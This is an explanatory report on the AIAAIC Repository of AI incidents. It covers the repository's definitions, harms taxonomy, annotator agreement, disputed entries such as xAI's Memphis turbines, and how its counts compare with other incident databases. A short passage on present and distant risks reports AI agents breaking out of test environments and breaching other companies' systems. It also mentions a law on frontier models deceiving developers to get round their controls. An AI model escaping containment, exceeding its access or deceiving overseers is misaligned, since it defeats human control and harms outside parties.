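# The AIAAIC Repository of AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies

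## What the Repository is, who runs it and why it was started

The AIAAIC Repository is a free public record of events and disputes involving artificial intelligence (AI), algorithms or automation. AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies" and is also the name of the initiative that keeps the record. Charlie Pownall, a communications consultant in London, started it in June 2019 and maintains it with the help of volunteers. The entries cover a broad range of subjects. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) cites one on a lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing copyright when they trained their models, and another on smog from the gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI.

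The Repository is available as a website and as a public Google Sheets spreadsheet. The website gives each entry its own page, lists entries by the year AIAAIC added them, and has a search bar. The spreadsheet contains the same entries, which readers can filter by location, industry, technology, system and other fields, according to the website text reproduced in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. People select the entries by hand from public sources, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes, whereas the OECD's monitor uses software to find and classify news stories.

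*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, March 2026) gives the most recent total, over 2,000 entries, and calls them all "real-world incidents". But AIAAIC sorts its entries into incidents and issues, and it had only about a thousand incidents in September 2024, so the total very probably includes both.

### Incident, issue, harm and risk

AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A failure that a company repairs and never mentions does not count, however much damage it did.

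AIAAIC's wording has changed over time. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) quotes a version that doesn't mention harm. By June 2026, when Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues consulted AIAAIC's definitions for *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the wording also required that the event "causes or potentially causes harm". The change matters when comparing old entries with new ones, because a public-relations crisis that posed no risk of harm could qualify only under the earlier wording. A near miss can still qualify under the later one.

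An issue is AIAAIC's second type of entry. It covers a concern or dispute about a system rather than a single sudden event, such as a long-running dispute over a city's use of facial recognition. The term can confuse people who use more than one database, because an AIAAIC issue may involve harm that people have suffered for years, while the editors of the separate AI Incident Database use "AI issue" for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected".

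AIAAIC's definition of harm comes from *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), which Pownall wrote with members of a volunteer working group. A harm is physical, psychological or other damage to third parties that comes from using an AI, algorithmic or automation system. It is actual if the public sources on the incident state that it happened, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely to happen. A risk is the possibility of a future harm, so a "potential harm" attached to an entry is hard to tell from a risk.

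### From a private project to a public record

The Repository began as a "private, professional project to better understand the reputational risks of artificial intelligence" and later became an open initiative in the public interest, according to AIAAIC's description in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It was still associated with Charlie Pownall after it opened; the AI Incident Database's *Travaux connexes*, a French-language page of related work, lists the collection as his.

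Pownall worked on reputational risk, so it was natural for him to keep a file of AI projects that went wrong in public. *Charlie Pownall*, his profile on the speaker-booking site SpeakerHub, describes him as a former journalist and speechwriter who advises organisations on reputation and crises, and who published a book in 2015 on how companies can protect themselves on social media. His first job was at the European Commission, where he rebutted false stories about Brussels known as "euromyths". His talks cover responding to data breaches, public crises at start-ups including Theranos and Uber, and answering false accusations in the news.

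The Repository's origin seems to have influenced what it records. "Disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" is language a crisis adviser might use, and the requirement that an event become public makes sense if reputation is at stake. Agarwal and Nene's list of the Repository's data fields includes one for the "media trigger" and divides harms into two groups. External harms affect individuals, society and the environment, while internal harms are the strategic and reputational, operational, financial and legal harms to the organisation behind the system. The 2024 definition emphasises third parties, which shifts the focus to the people affected.

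The collection grew quickly after it opened, though the published totals differ. In July 2024, Abercrombie and colleagues reported that it held more than 1,500 incidents and issues, drawn from an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports. Agarwal and Nene counted 1,009 incidents and 411 issues as of September 2024, for a total of 1,420, which is lower than the figure from two months before. They also cite an entry numbered 1724, which is higher than both totals, so the entry numbers can't be used as a count.

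### How AIAAIC runs it

Pownall, the founder, was also managing editor in March 2025. The public can propose entries through AIAAIC's online form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. AIAAIC reviews each submission against the criteria in its user guide.

The best-documented volunteer work is on the harms taxonomy. From June 2023, more than 25 people answered an open call and took part in a personal capacity. They met at least once every two weeks and made decisions by "rough consensus", a practice of internet engineers in which a group moves ahead once it has dealt with the serious objections, even if some members still disagree. The volunteers used this process to work out how to classify harms, and the Repository may not use it for daily editing or to settle disputed entries.

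AIAAIC describes the Repository as independent of government and industry. The description in the OECD's catalogue is AIAAIC's own, and the OECD states there that it does not vet or endorse the tools it lists. Abercrombie and colleagues write that the taxonomy was developed without financial support from companies or governments. They say this matters because research funded by large technology companies may lean towards favourable findings and play down the risks. Their claim covers only funding, and several of the authors had employers with a stake in the subject, including Volkswagen's machine learning laboratory and India's Department of Telecommunications. They took part as private individuals, which is a reasonable safeguard, but a weaker one than having no such ties. AIAAIC's page on how it manages the Repository, linked from the spreadsheet's cover sheet, is the place to start for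 information on the organisation's legal form and current income.

In a July 2024 copy of the same cover sheet, AIAAIC allows readers to use, copy, adapt and redistribute the data under terms on a linked page. Anyone who plans to republish entries should read the current terms first. In that copy, AIAAIC restricted both the data on impacts and the collections of entries by topic to "Premium members only". The notice has the word "free" in brackets before "access", which suggests that membership cost nothing. Agarwal and Nene found the same restriction on the harm fields when they examined the Repository.

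That evidence is from 2024 and early 2025, so the restriction may no longer be in force. A person who downloaded the public sheet in 2024 could see which company deployed a system, in which country and for what purpose, but not what harm AIAAIC thought had resulted. If a study from that period reports harms "from AIAAIC", the researchers either had member access or coded the entries themselves, and these are different kinds of evidence. The restriction also seems somewhat at odds with what AIAAIC campaigns for.

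### The case for openness and for present harms

AIAAIC mainly demands that the makers and users of these systems be open about them. On its submission form, it says it is especially interested in cases that involve demonstrable harm and cases in which the "actual or perceived opacity" of a system or its governance helped cause a controversy. Opacity here can mean that nobody can explain how a model works, or that a public agency won't disclose which model it bought.

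Abercrombie and colleagues give the reasons for keeping a public record of AI failures. Where no law requires disclosure, a developer has little to gain from admitting that its system failed and much to lose legally, financially and in reputation. Citizens therefore hear plenty about AI but little about the damage it does, and people who don't recognise a harm seldom report it. Companies' complaint systems are often hard to find and slow to answer. A record built from outside sources is meant to get round these problems, since it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. But someone else must first discover the failure, so the record will miss the cases that companies hide most successfully.

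The second part of AIAAIC's position is a complaint by the same authors that researchers have spent much less effort on the near-term harms of AI than others have spent on its benefits, opportunities and risks. As evidence, they cite Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's article "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction", which argues for the view but does not really measure where research effort goes.

Pownall and Maki Kanayama, a privacy lawyer who contributes to AIAAIC, took the point further in *Risks vs. Harms* (2025), an opinion piece for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit. They define risks as "negative impacts that will occur" and harms as damage or loss that has already occurred. (The "will" must be a slip, since a risk may never happen.) They argue that industry and academia regularly confuse the terms, and give four examples. Microsoft lists "inadequate fail-safes" as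 a harm, although a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell treat security breaches as a harm in a paper on society-scale risks. A Google DeepMind paper on language models uses the two words interchangeably. The International AI Safety Report, prepared for the Paris summit of 2025, described AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards, which are threats still to come.

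Pownall and Kanayama offer several explanations for the focus on risk. There are no standard definitions, and each industry and regulator has its own. Media hype makes superintelligence a better story than a biased hiring tool, and some researchers find long-range risk more intellectually attractive because they can treat it mathematically. Their most pointed claim is that a focus on risk "allows corporations to deflect accountability", because a firm can talk in public about what AI might do one day without committing to anything about what its products are doing now.

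Companies may plausibly have this incentive, but the claim that they act on it lacks support, because the essay has no example of a firm that escaped the consequences of a present harm by talking about future risk. One of the essay's own examples even suggests the opposite. Microsoft used the word "harm" for something that is only a risk, which is odd for a company that wants to avoid the word.

AIAAIC's own practice doesn't always follow the essay's distinctions either. Its taxonomy lets annotators record potential harms, and its current definition of an incident covers events that only might cause harm. The taxonomy also has an entry for "over-reliance", meaning an excessive belief in a system's accuracy that results in anxiety, complacency and other effects. By the test that Pownall and Kanayama apply to security breaches, over-reliance looks more like a cause of harm than a harm. Their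 case for separating the terms still stands, but these examples suggest that people confuse the terms because they are hard to tell apart, rather than to be evasive.

People who study future risks can reply that their work has another purpose, because a record of past harm helps to assign responsibility and prevent repetition but is of little use against a kind of failure that has not happened yet. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates harms that have occurred from harms that may occur so that researchers can study both. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. California has introduced a partial equivalent in SB 53, which requires developers to report certain cases in which a frontier model deceives them to get round their controls,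 even if no one is harmed, provided that the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The boundary between present and distant AI risks also moves. In March 2025, Pownall and Kanayama could treat discriminatory hiring algorithms as the real problem and AI as "an autonomous rogue entity" as a distant prospect. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts how AI agents have since broken out of test environments and intruded on other companies' systems. In one case, agents from OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach was far from the catastrophe in the headlines, but it was a sudden public event with a victim, which is what AIAAIC means by an incident. Researchers were studying loss of control before there were any such incidents to record.

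Pownall and Kanayama want policy to support long-term research on existential risk as long as it doesn't overshadow urgent problems. They also call for independent bodies to monitor present harms while governments prepare for future ones. It remains in dispute whether attention to future risks comes at the expense of present harms. Pownall and Kanayama assert that everyday harms have been "pushed aside" but offer no measure of this.

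### Whether a campaigner can keep a neutral record

Abercrombie and colleagues promise journalists "evidence-based, impartial data" from incident databases, but concede in the same paper that "taxonomies are political projects". Both statements can be true, depending on the part of the record in question.

Readers can check AIAAIC's summary of an incident against its sources, because the submission form asks for links to trusted news, research, investigations or audits. The choice of what to enter is harder to check, and AIAAIC's public position probably does affect that choice. An editor who thinks opacity is the central problem will notice cases of opacity. An editor who sees harm throughout the AI industry, including its power supply, will include the smog at xAI's data centre, an entry Agarwal and Nene object to because no AI application caused the smog. Abercrombie and colleagues say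 openly that "negative reports" drive the collection.

Pownall edits a record of corporate failures but has also been paid to defend companies against accusations. The SpeakerHub profile mentions work "defending Huawei and other organisations". This is no evidence that any client's entry received gentler treatment, but it is a reason for AIAAIC to publish a rule on how its editor handles entries about clients, and for researchers studying a particular company to compare the Repository's entries on it with those in another database.

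## How an event is admitted and classified

In 2024 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, ran gas turbines at a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, without permits. Environmental groups complained to officials, the press reported it, and AIAAIC added it to the Repository as entry AIAAIC1724. It is a good case to follow through the process because there is plenty of reporting on it and because Agarwal and Nene argue that AIAAIC should not have admitted it as an AI incident.

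### From the form to the spreadsheet

Anyone can report a case through AIAAIC's online form. Submitters must give their real name and email address, a short description of the event, the date it happened or escalated, and the places where it began and spread. They must also name the organisations that developed, operated or deployed the system, give the topic of concern (privacy or surveillance, for example) and describe the actual or potential impact. The system's name is optional. The form has a question about which organisations were affected but none about which people, perhaps because of AIAAIC's origins in corporate reputation. AIAAIC keeps the reports confidential and its published entries have no field for the submitter, so readers can't tell whether a case came from a victim, a competitor or AIAAIC itself.

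The submitter must also provide links to trusted sources. Abercrombie and colleagues note that AIAAIC accepts legal dockets, research reports and other materials as well as news reports. It can therefore record a lawsuit that no newspaper covered. But a complaint in a docket gives only one side's account, and the case may enter the Repository long before a court rules on it.

AIAAIC then reviews the submission by hand. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) cites manual review as one reason for using the Repository and the AI Incident Database instead of the OECD's automated monitor. An editor can check a submission against its sources but has no power to inspect a company's systems or records.

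The form has no question about whether the case is an incident or an issue, so the editor presumably decides. The decision can be difficult, as with the Memphis turbines. They ran for months and the area's smog was an old problem, which suggests an issue, but the complaint and the press coverage were sudden and public, which suggests an incident. Agarwal and Nene call the entry an incident. The choice matters to anyone who filters by type. Li and colleagues warn that harms that build up over time, such as a loss of human creativity, are unlikely to appear in a database of single events. AIAAIC's issues can cover some of these harms, but a researcher who downloads only the incidents will miss them.

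### What the fields let a user ask

The table follows the order of the fields that Agarwal and Nene found in the Repository in 2024. The values for the turbines come from press reports and other databases, and AIAAIC's own values may differ.

| Field | What a user can ask | The xAI turbines |
|---|---|---|
| ID and headline | Which entry is this? | AIAAIC1724, smog from a data centre's turbines |
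| Type | Was it a sudden event or a continuing concern? | Incident, though arguably an issue |
| Released | When did the system come out? | 2024 |
| Occurred | When did the event happen? | 2024 |
| Country | Where did it happen? | United States |
| Sector | Which industry was involved? | Technology |
| Deployer | Who used the system? | xAI |
| Developer | Who built it? | xAI |
| System name | Which product was it? | Colossus, a supercomputer |
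| Technology | What kind of technology was it? | Supercomputer for machine learning |
| Purpose | What was it for? | Training the chatbot Grok |
| Media trigger | What brought the matter to public attention? | A letter to officials |
| Issue | What was the concern? | Environment |
| Transparency | What was hidden or hard to challenge? | Little public input on the project |
| Harms | Who or what suffered? | Air quality, possibly residents' health |
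| Description and links | What is the evidence? | News reports |

The letter and the complaint about public input come from The Daily Beast, which reports that the site had 18 turbines emitting nitrogen oxides, a contributor to smog. The link to Grok comes from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1144*.

The fields are most useful in combination. A user can search for systems that police forces deployed in one country, or for every dispute over a particular developer's products, whoever bought them. The second search requires separate fields for deployer and developer. An earlier comparison of databases, Turri and Dzombak's *Why We Need to Know More*, lists only "Operator(s)" for AIAAIC, so anyone using an old copy of the spreadsheet should check which columns it has. The word "issue" can also be confusing because it is both a type of entry and the name of a field for the topic of concern,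 so an incident can have an "issue", such as privacy.

Agarwal and Nene found that the repository has no fields for the affected parties or for an incident's severity, cause or software version. Without a severity field, a count of entries gives a fatal crash the same weight as an embarrassing chatbot reply.

The harm field in this version separates external harms from internal harms to the organisation behind the system. In the turbine case, smog is an external harm to the environment, and any illness it causes is an external harm to individuals. The lawsuits and bad press are internal harms to xAI. The split is useful to a manager who wants to know how a failure harmed the company, but much less useful to someone studying the people affected, because the "individual" category could cover a wrongful arrest, an addiction or a lost job.

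### The 2024 harms taxonomy

Abercrombie and colleagues write that the Repository was becoming hard to manage, partly because its classification was limited and partly because generative AI and emotion recognition had brought new kinds of harm. They also wanted a scheme that ordinary people could understand, since they thought most existing ones served officials and specialists.

The volunteer working group first surveyed about 50 users by email on the Repository's limits and what they needed from it. The users included people from Mozilla, University College London and Australia's national science agency. The volunteers then reviewed existing taxonomies, drew on human rights charters for their first definitions, and showed a draft to outside experts in law, economics, politics and other subjects. After that, they tested the scheme on real entries and revised it each week where their classifications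 differed.

The result has nine harm types, which the group divided into 69 specific harms.

| Harm type | Number of specific harms | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Impersonation or identity theft |
| Physical | 4 | Bodily injury |
| Psychological | 11 | Addiction |
| Reputational | 2 | Defamation |
| Financial and business | 7 | Loss of livelihood |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Discrimination |
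| Societal and cultural | 15 | Job losses |
| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference |
| Environmental | 8 | Excessive water consumption |

The taxonomy's financial and business type covers strategic, operational, legal and financial harm to an organisation, which is close to the old scheme's list of internal harms. This fits poorly with the taxonomy's definition of harm as damage to third parties, because it is unclear whether a company that deploys a faulty system counts as a third party.

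Annotators could list as many harms as they found for each event. A man wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match loses his liberty and may also lose his job and suffer lasting trauma, which would count as three specific harms under three types. Some harms can be both individual and collective. One person's declining health is a physical harm, while damage to public health is a societal one, and a system that makes enough people ill causes both. The total number of harms will therefore be larger than the number of events. The uneven length of the lists may also affect the totals, since annotators can choose from fifteen specific societal harms but only two reputational ones.

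Annotators also label each harm "actual" or "potential", depending on whether public sources state that it happened or only suggest that it is likely. This makes the label easier to apply, but it also makes the label depend on how reporters and campaigners describe a case. *‘How come I can’t breathe?’* (Wittenberg, 2025) reported that xAI's turbines were putting smog-forming pollution into an area that already led Tennessee in emergency visits for asthma. *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* (Jia, Titu and Batbaatar) found that air pollution in a nearby neighbourhood got only slightly worse. An annotator with both articles could fairly mark pollution as actual and illness as potential. Someone who had read only a letter of complaint might mark both as actual. The taxonomy's definition of pollution blurs the distinction further, because it includes "actual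 or potential" pollution.

### How well the annotators agreed

From February to April 2024, the volunteers ran nine rounds of tests and produced over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents from the Repository, or about 26 per incident. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) describes 816 annotations from four weeks of that period. Each links an incident to a harm and to one group of affected people, such as workers or users, so one person could produce several annotations for the same incident. The annotations identify the group harmed, which the spreadsheet's fields do not.

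The group measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for the agreement people would reach by luck:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often annotators gave different labels to the same item. Expected disagreement is how often the labels would differ if someone shuffled them at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

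In an invented example, two annotators label ten harms as actual or potential. They agree that five are actual and three are potential, and disagree about the other two, so observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. Together they used "actual" twelve times and "potential" eight times. Two labels drawn at random from those twenty would differ with a probability of (2 × 12 × 8) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.505. Alpha is 1 − (0.2 ÷ 0.505), or about 0.60.

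Now suppose they agree on eight harms again, but call all eight actual. They still agree 80% of the time, but "actual" now makes up eighteen of the twenty labels, so expected disagreement drops to about 0.19 and alpha to about −0.06. Agreeing is easy when nearly everything gets the same label, so a raw percentage would not be enough to show that the taxonomy works.

Abercrombie and colleagues used software to calculate alpha for each incident. They expected the average to rise towards 1 as the definitions improved, but they don't report the value they reached. The nine rounds show that the group worked hard on the definitions, but not how reliable the finished scheme is. The 39 incidents were also a small part of the collection, and the volunteers chose some for being clearly different from one another.

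The taxonomy has other limits, which its developers acknowledge. When it was published, nobody outside the working group had tested it. It had taken hundreds of hours of volunteer work, which they thought might not be sustainable. It describes harms but not their causes, and they warn that putting a harm in a standard category can make it seem less serious than it was for the person harmed. The environmental part may be the least tested, since the categories that Vei and colleagues list from the annotation data don't include an environmental one. The list does include both "Emotional & Psychological" and "Psychological", apparently because the scheme was still changing.

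Li and colleagues, who are outside AIAAIC, have since combined the taxonomy with another scheme to classify incidents involving generative AI. To do so, they turned privacy, a single specific harm in the original, into a category covering privacy and security, and added a harm called "overburdening ecosystems". Their work suggests that the taxonomy is a good starting point for other researchers, but it doesn't test the original version.

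It is unclear whether the live Repository has adopted the scheme. Agarwal and Nene, whose counts date from September 2024, two months after the taxonomy came out, still found the external and internal headings. Vei and colleagues describe the AIAAIC dataset as following the new taxonomy, but their data came from the annotation tool and may not reflect the live Repository. A user can check the column headings in the current spreadsheet. If they are still "external" and "internal", the nine types don't apply. Even if AIAAIC has changed the headings, its editors may not have reclassified older entries.

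### Three disputed entries

Agarwal and Nene dispute the turbine entry because no AI application caused the smog. They object for the same reason to AIAAIC1695, which covers waste from a Microsoft data centre in the Indian village of Mekaguda. They also doubt that AIAAIC1561, the copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, fits the OECD's definition of an AI incident.

These objections rest on a narrow rule that the output or behaviour of an AI system must cause the harm. In CSET's version, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, someone or something must have experienced a harm that "can be directly linked to a consequence of the behavior of" an AI system. The main argument for the rule is that people keep incident records to learn from failures. Developers can learn something about chatbots from one that gives dangerous medical advice, but the lesson of the Memphis turbines is about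 permits and pollution controls, and it would be the same if the building housed a bank's computers. The rule also sets a limit, because if a data centre's power supply counts, it is hard to say why the factory that made its chips, or the mine that supplied the factory, should not.

AIAAIC's rule is broader. On its form, AIAAIC invites cases "driven by or relating to" AI, algorithms or automation, and "relating to" is wide enough for all three entries. Its taxonomy is also broad. The environmental type includes damage that a system causes indirectly, and the societal harms include using underpaid workers to develop a system. The case for this approach is that AI can hurt people who never encounter its outputs. xAI installed the turbines to train AI, and a record limited to outputs would leave out the neighbours who breathe the fumes.

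Other databases have also departed from the narrow rule for the turbines. The AI Incident Database admitted the Memphis case and later a second one, *Incident 1677*, about turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The software behind the OECD's monitor has classified the case inconsistently. In the OECD's *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Environmental Backlash Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* (2024), it classed the case as an AI incident because the use of an AI system had indirectly harmed the environment. The OECD's *xAI's 'Colossus' Supercomputer Fuels Health and Environmental Concerns* (2025) contains conflicting classifications on one page. For one news article, the software attributed the harm to the turbines rather than the AI system, so it did not class the case as an incident. For another, it counted the pollution as harm because the supercomputer depended on the turbines. The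 dispute continued after the original entry, and by July 2026 legal action had forced the company to commit to removing 69 turbines from the two sites within a year, according to the OECD's *SpaceXAI Data Centers Cause Environmental Harm Through Unpermitted Gas Turbines* (2026).

The Mekaguda entry is much harder to defend. In July 2023, 56 residents petitioned a court against Microsoft and 35 other companies and government bodies. They alleged that Microsoft had taken land beyond its plot and dumped industrial waste in a lake, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In May 2024 a judge refused to order the company to stop the alleged activities while the case was pending, Data Center Dynamics reported. A year after the petition, Microsoft had completed only 70% of the building, and an unfinished data centre does not run AI. The residents may be right about the waste, but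 the entry doesn't seem to meet AIAAIC's own definition of harm, which requires that the damage result from the *use* of a system.

Whether the copyright suit fits the OECD definition depends on which version is used. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* quotes a short version that covers harm to people, property or the environment and infringements of human rights. A copyright claim does not obviously fit that version. But the OECD's 2024 definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, covers the development of AI systems as well as their use, and includes breaches of laws that protect intellectual property. If a court finds that the companies infringed copyright in training, the case would fit. Until then it is an allegation, which AIAAIC can reasonably record as long as readers don't treat it as a proven breach. The taxonomy also includes a category for it, "IP/copyright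 loss", under autonomy.

The broad rule makes sense for a public record of how the AI industry harms people, and the narrow one for a study of how AI systems fail. The Repository could serve both purposes if AIAAIC added a field for the source of the harm, with separate values for a system's outputs, its training and its infrastructure. Without that field, a researcher who wants only failures of AI systems has to read the entries and remove the others by hand.

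## Choosing a database and reading its counts

A researcher who wants only failures of AI systems may do better to use another database, such as the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor, than to filter the Repository by hand. Each has its own rule for which entries to include, and that rule greatly affects the totals.

### How the other two databases work

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Under the editors' guide, last revised in October 2026, they need a specific event, an identifiable AI system and at least one source that supports the account. They also ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors can admit a case in which a robot moves dangerously until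 a worker cuts the power, but they usually reject one in which the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

The AI Incident Database also separates incidents from reports. An incident is the event, and a report is a document about it, so one incident may have many reports. The guide gives the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates, the editors add the regulator's notice to the existing incident, and the number of incidents stays the same.

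The OECD's monitor uses software at every step. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models from OpenAI then sort the AI-related events. An event is an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could. The models also classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. For example, if two of the three articles on an incident discuss only what might happen, the event is labeled a hazard.

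The software groups articles on an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will likely become a separate event. In the ambulance example, coverage of a regulator's notice a month later could therefore add a second entry to the monitor. Even stories from the same day can end up in separate entries. On 12 September 2026, the monitor had one entry on AI company leaders calling for slower development and another on Anthropic and OpenAI agreeing to slow down, which look like the same news. It classed both as hazards, though neither described anything an AI system had done.

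The software also readily classifies events as incidents. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident, on the grounds that AI had led to a violation of labour rights. A human editor might well have asked which right had been violated and which AI system was responsible.

The table's figure for the size of the AI Incident Database comes from the incident numbering on its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. The true total is probably a little lower, because editors retire the numbers of duplicate incidents.

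| | AIAAIC Repository | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Charlie Pownall and volunteers | Responsible AI Collaborative | OECD, with its expert group on AI incidents |
| What counts as an entry | An incident or issue involving AI, algorithms or automation | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | A harm linked to AI (incident) or a plausible future one (hazard) |
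| Sources | News, court dockets, research and other public reports | News, court filings, official notices, some social media posts | News articles |
| Selection | By hand | By hand | By software |
| Public submissions | Yes | Yes | In development |
| Main fields | Country, sector, technology, purpose, deployer, developer, issue, transparency | Date, deployer, developer, harmed parties, systems involved | Country, industry, people affected, harm type, AI task |
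| Access | Website and spreadsheet; harm data for members only in 2024 | Website and full download | Searchable website |
| Latest size | Over 2,000 entries (March 2026) | Incidents numbered up to 1697 (September 2026) | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |

The monitor's total had been about 17,629 in mid-September 2026, so the OECD added about 1,300 entries in eight weeks. That is more than three-quarters of all the incidents the AI Incident Database had ever listed.

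Agarwal and Nene compared the fields of the two hand-edited databases in 2024. They counted thirteen fields that the Repository had and the AI Incident Database lacked, including location, sector, technology and purpose. Five of the thirteen were the members-only harm fields. They found only two fields that the Repository lacked and the AI Incident Database had, a summary of the incident and the affected parties.

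Parts of that comparison are now out of date. The AI Incident Database's editors now record the systems involved by name (such as ChatGPT) and by class (such as chatbots), which covers the product's name and much of its technology. They don't have to fill in this field for older incidents, so a search by technology may miss more of the early cases than the recent ones. The main fields still don't include country or sector. Agarwal and Nene also marked the AI Incident Database as having no links to news articles, which seems wrong because it stores the address and text of every report.

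### Which database suits which question

The Repository is the best starting point for a search by sector, technology or purpose, such as facial recognition in schools. It is also the natural choice for long disputes that don't centre on a single event, and for algorithms too simple to count as AI. AIAAIC tells users to copy the spreadsheet before filtering it, and the copy is worth keeping because the original will change.

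The AI Incident Database is better for finding everything written about one event, because its editors put the news stories, court filings and official responses in one place. It also suits questions about who was harmed, since editors tag groups such as job applicants or pedestrians. Questions about particular companies are harder to answer. TIME reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told the magazine that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, Meta is implicated, but the reports don't identify the tool that made the scam. A count by company therefore depends partly on which companies reporters could identify.

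The OECD's monitor is the database to use for measuring the volume of news coverage. The OECD calls it an "automated media discourse monitor", and *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, used it to compare the shares of coverage given to 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. The monitor covers many languages, so it can also turn up cases that the English-language press ignored. Entries need checking against the articles before use, because a language model writes each summary and its tags from at most three of them.

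### The 26-fold rise

The best-known number drawn from the Repository appeared in the 2023 edition of the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The chapter *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023) reported that the number of new incidents and controversies was 26 times greater in 2021 than in 2012. The chapter's highlights list this figure under the heading "The number of incidents concerning the misuse of AI is rapidly rising."

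The data don't fully support the heading, because the Repository also covers controversies in which nobody had misused anything. Ngo's examples from 2022 include Intel developing a system to read students' emotions and Midjourney creating an image generator. People had reason to object to both, but neither was a misuse like the faked video of Ukraine's president surrendering, which is on the same list.

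The chart gives 260 incidents and controversies for 2021. It has no number on the bar for 2012, but 260 ÷ 26 is 10, so the whole comparison rests on about ten events. Pownall started the Repository in 2019, which means that he and the volunteers must have found those ten years afterwards. If they later found a few more, the ratio would drop quickly:

| Extra events found for 2012 | Total for 2012 | 2021 total ÷ 2012 total |
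|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 26 |
| 1 | 11 | 23.6 |
| 3 | 13 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 13 |

Ten extra events in 2021 would barely change the 26-fold rise, since 270 ÷ 10 is 27, but ten extra in 2012 would halve it to 13-fold. Missing events affect the upward trend much less than they affect the multiple. A 26-fold rise over nine years is growth of about 44% a year, and a 13-fold rise is still about 33%. The increase would disappear only if a very large number of events from 2012 were missing.

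Ngo gave sensible caveats in the body of the chapter. She left out 2022 because new submissions go through a lengthy vetting process. She attributed the rise to greater use of AI and greater awareness of how people can misuse it, and added that tracking had improved, so older incidents may be underreported. The highlights include the points about use and awareness but omit the one about older incidents, which bears most directly on the number 26.

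### Why the later figures don't continue the series

The AI Index changed its source in the next edition. Reuel's *Responsible AI* (2024) counted 123 incidents in 2023 using the AI Incident Database, and mentioned AIAAIC only in a footnote as "another database". Its discussion of incidents gives no reason for the switch. The closest thing to an explanation is in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), which says the Index "continues to rely on" the AI Incident Database because of its reliability and stable records. These may or may not be the reasons it switched.

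| AI Index edition | Source | Year counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AIAAIC Repository | 2021 | 260 |
| 2024 | AI Incident Database | 2023 | 123 |
| 2025 | AI Incident Database | 2024 | 233 |
| 2026 | AI Incident Database | 2025 | 362 |

Counts from the Repository and the AI Incident Database can't be joined into one series because the two have different inclusion rules. The Repository includes issues and non-AI algorithms, while the AI Incident Database requires a specific event and a causal role for AI. Reuel's count of 123 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2023 was a 32.3% increase on the year before, which puts 2022 at 93. Joining that to the Repository's 260 for 2021 would show a 64% fall that didn't happen, in a year when ChatGPT came out and AI use was spreading. In September 2024, Agarwal and Nene counted 759 incidents in the AI Incident Database, just over half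 the Repository's total at the time.

The small base year was still a problem after the switch. Reuel reported that incidents had grown "by over twentyfold" since 2013, so the 2013 total was at most six. If it was six, finding one more incident from that year would reduce the increase to less than eighteenfold.

Counts for recent years also change. The AI Index's figure for 2024 was 233, but by July 2025 the AI Incident Database showed 265 for that year, according to The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025). The Index's 2026 edition still compared its new figure of 362 with the old 233, which gives growth of 55%. Measured against 265, growth is 37%. The Index's comparison is defensible because the 362 will also rise as editors work through older reports, so both counts were taken at a similar stage. But it works only if the editors are equally quick each year. Stanford HAI warns in a footnote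 that past totals change, although another footnote praises stable records.

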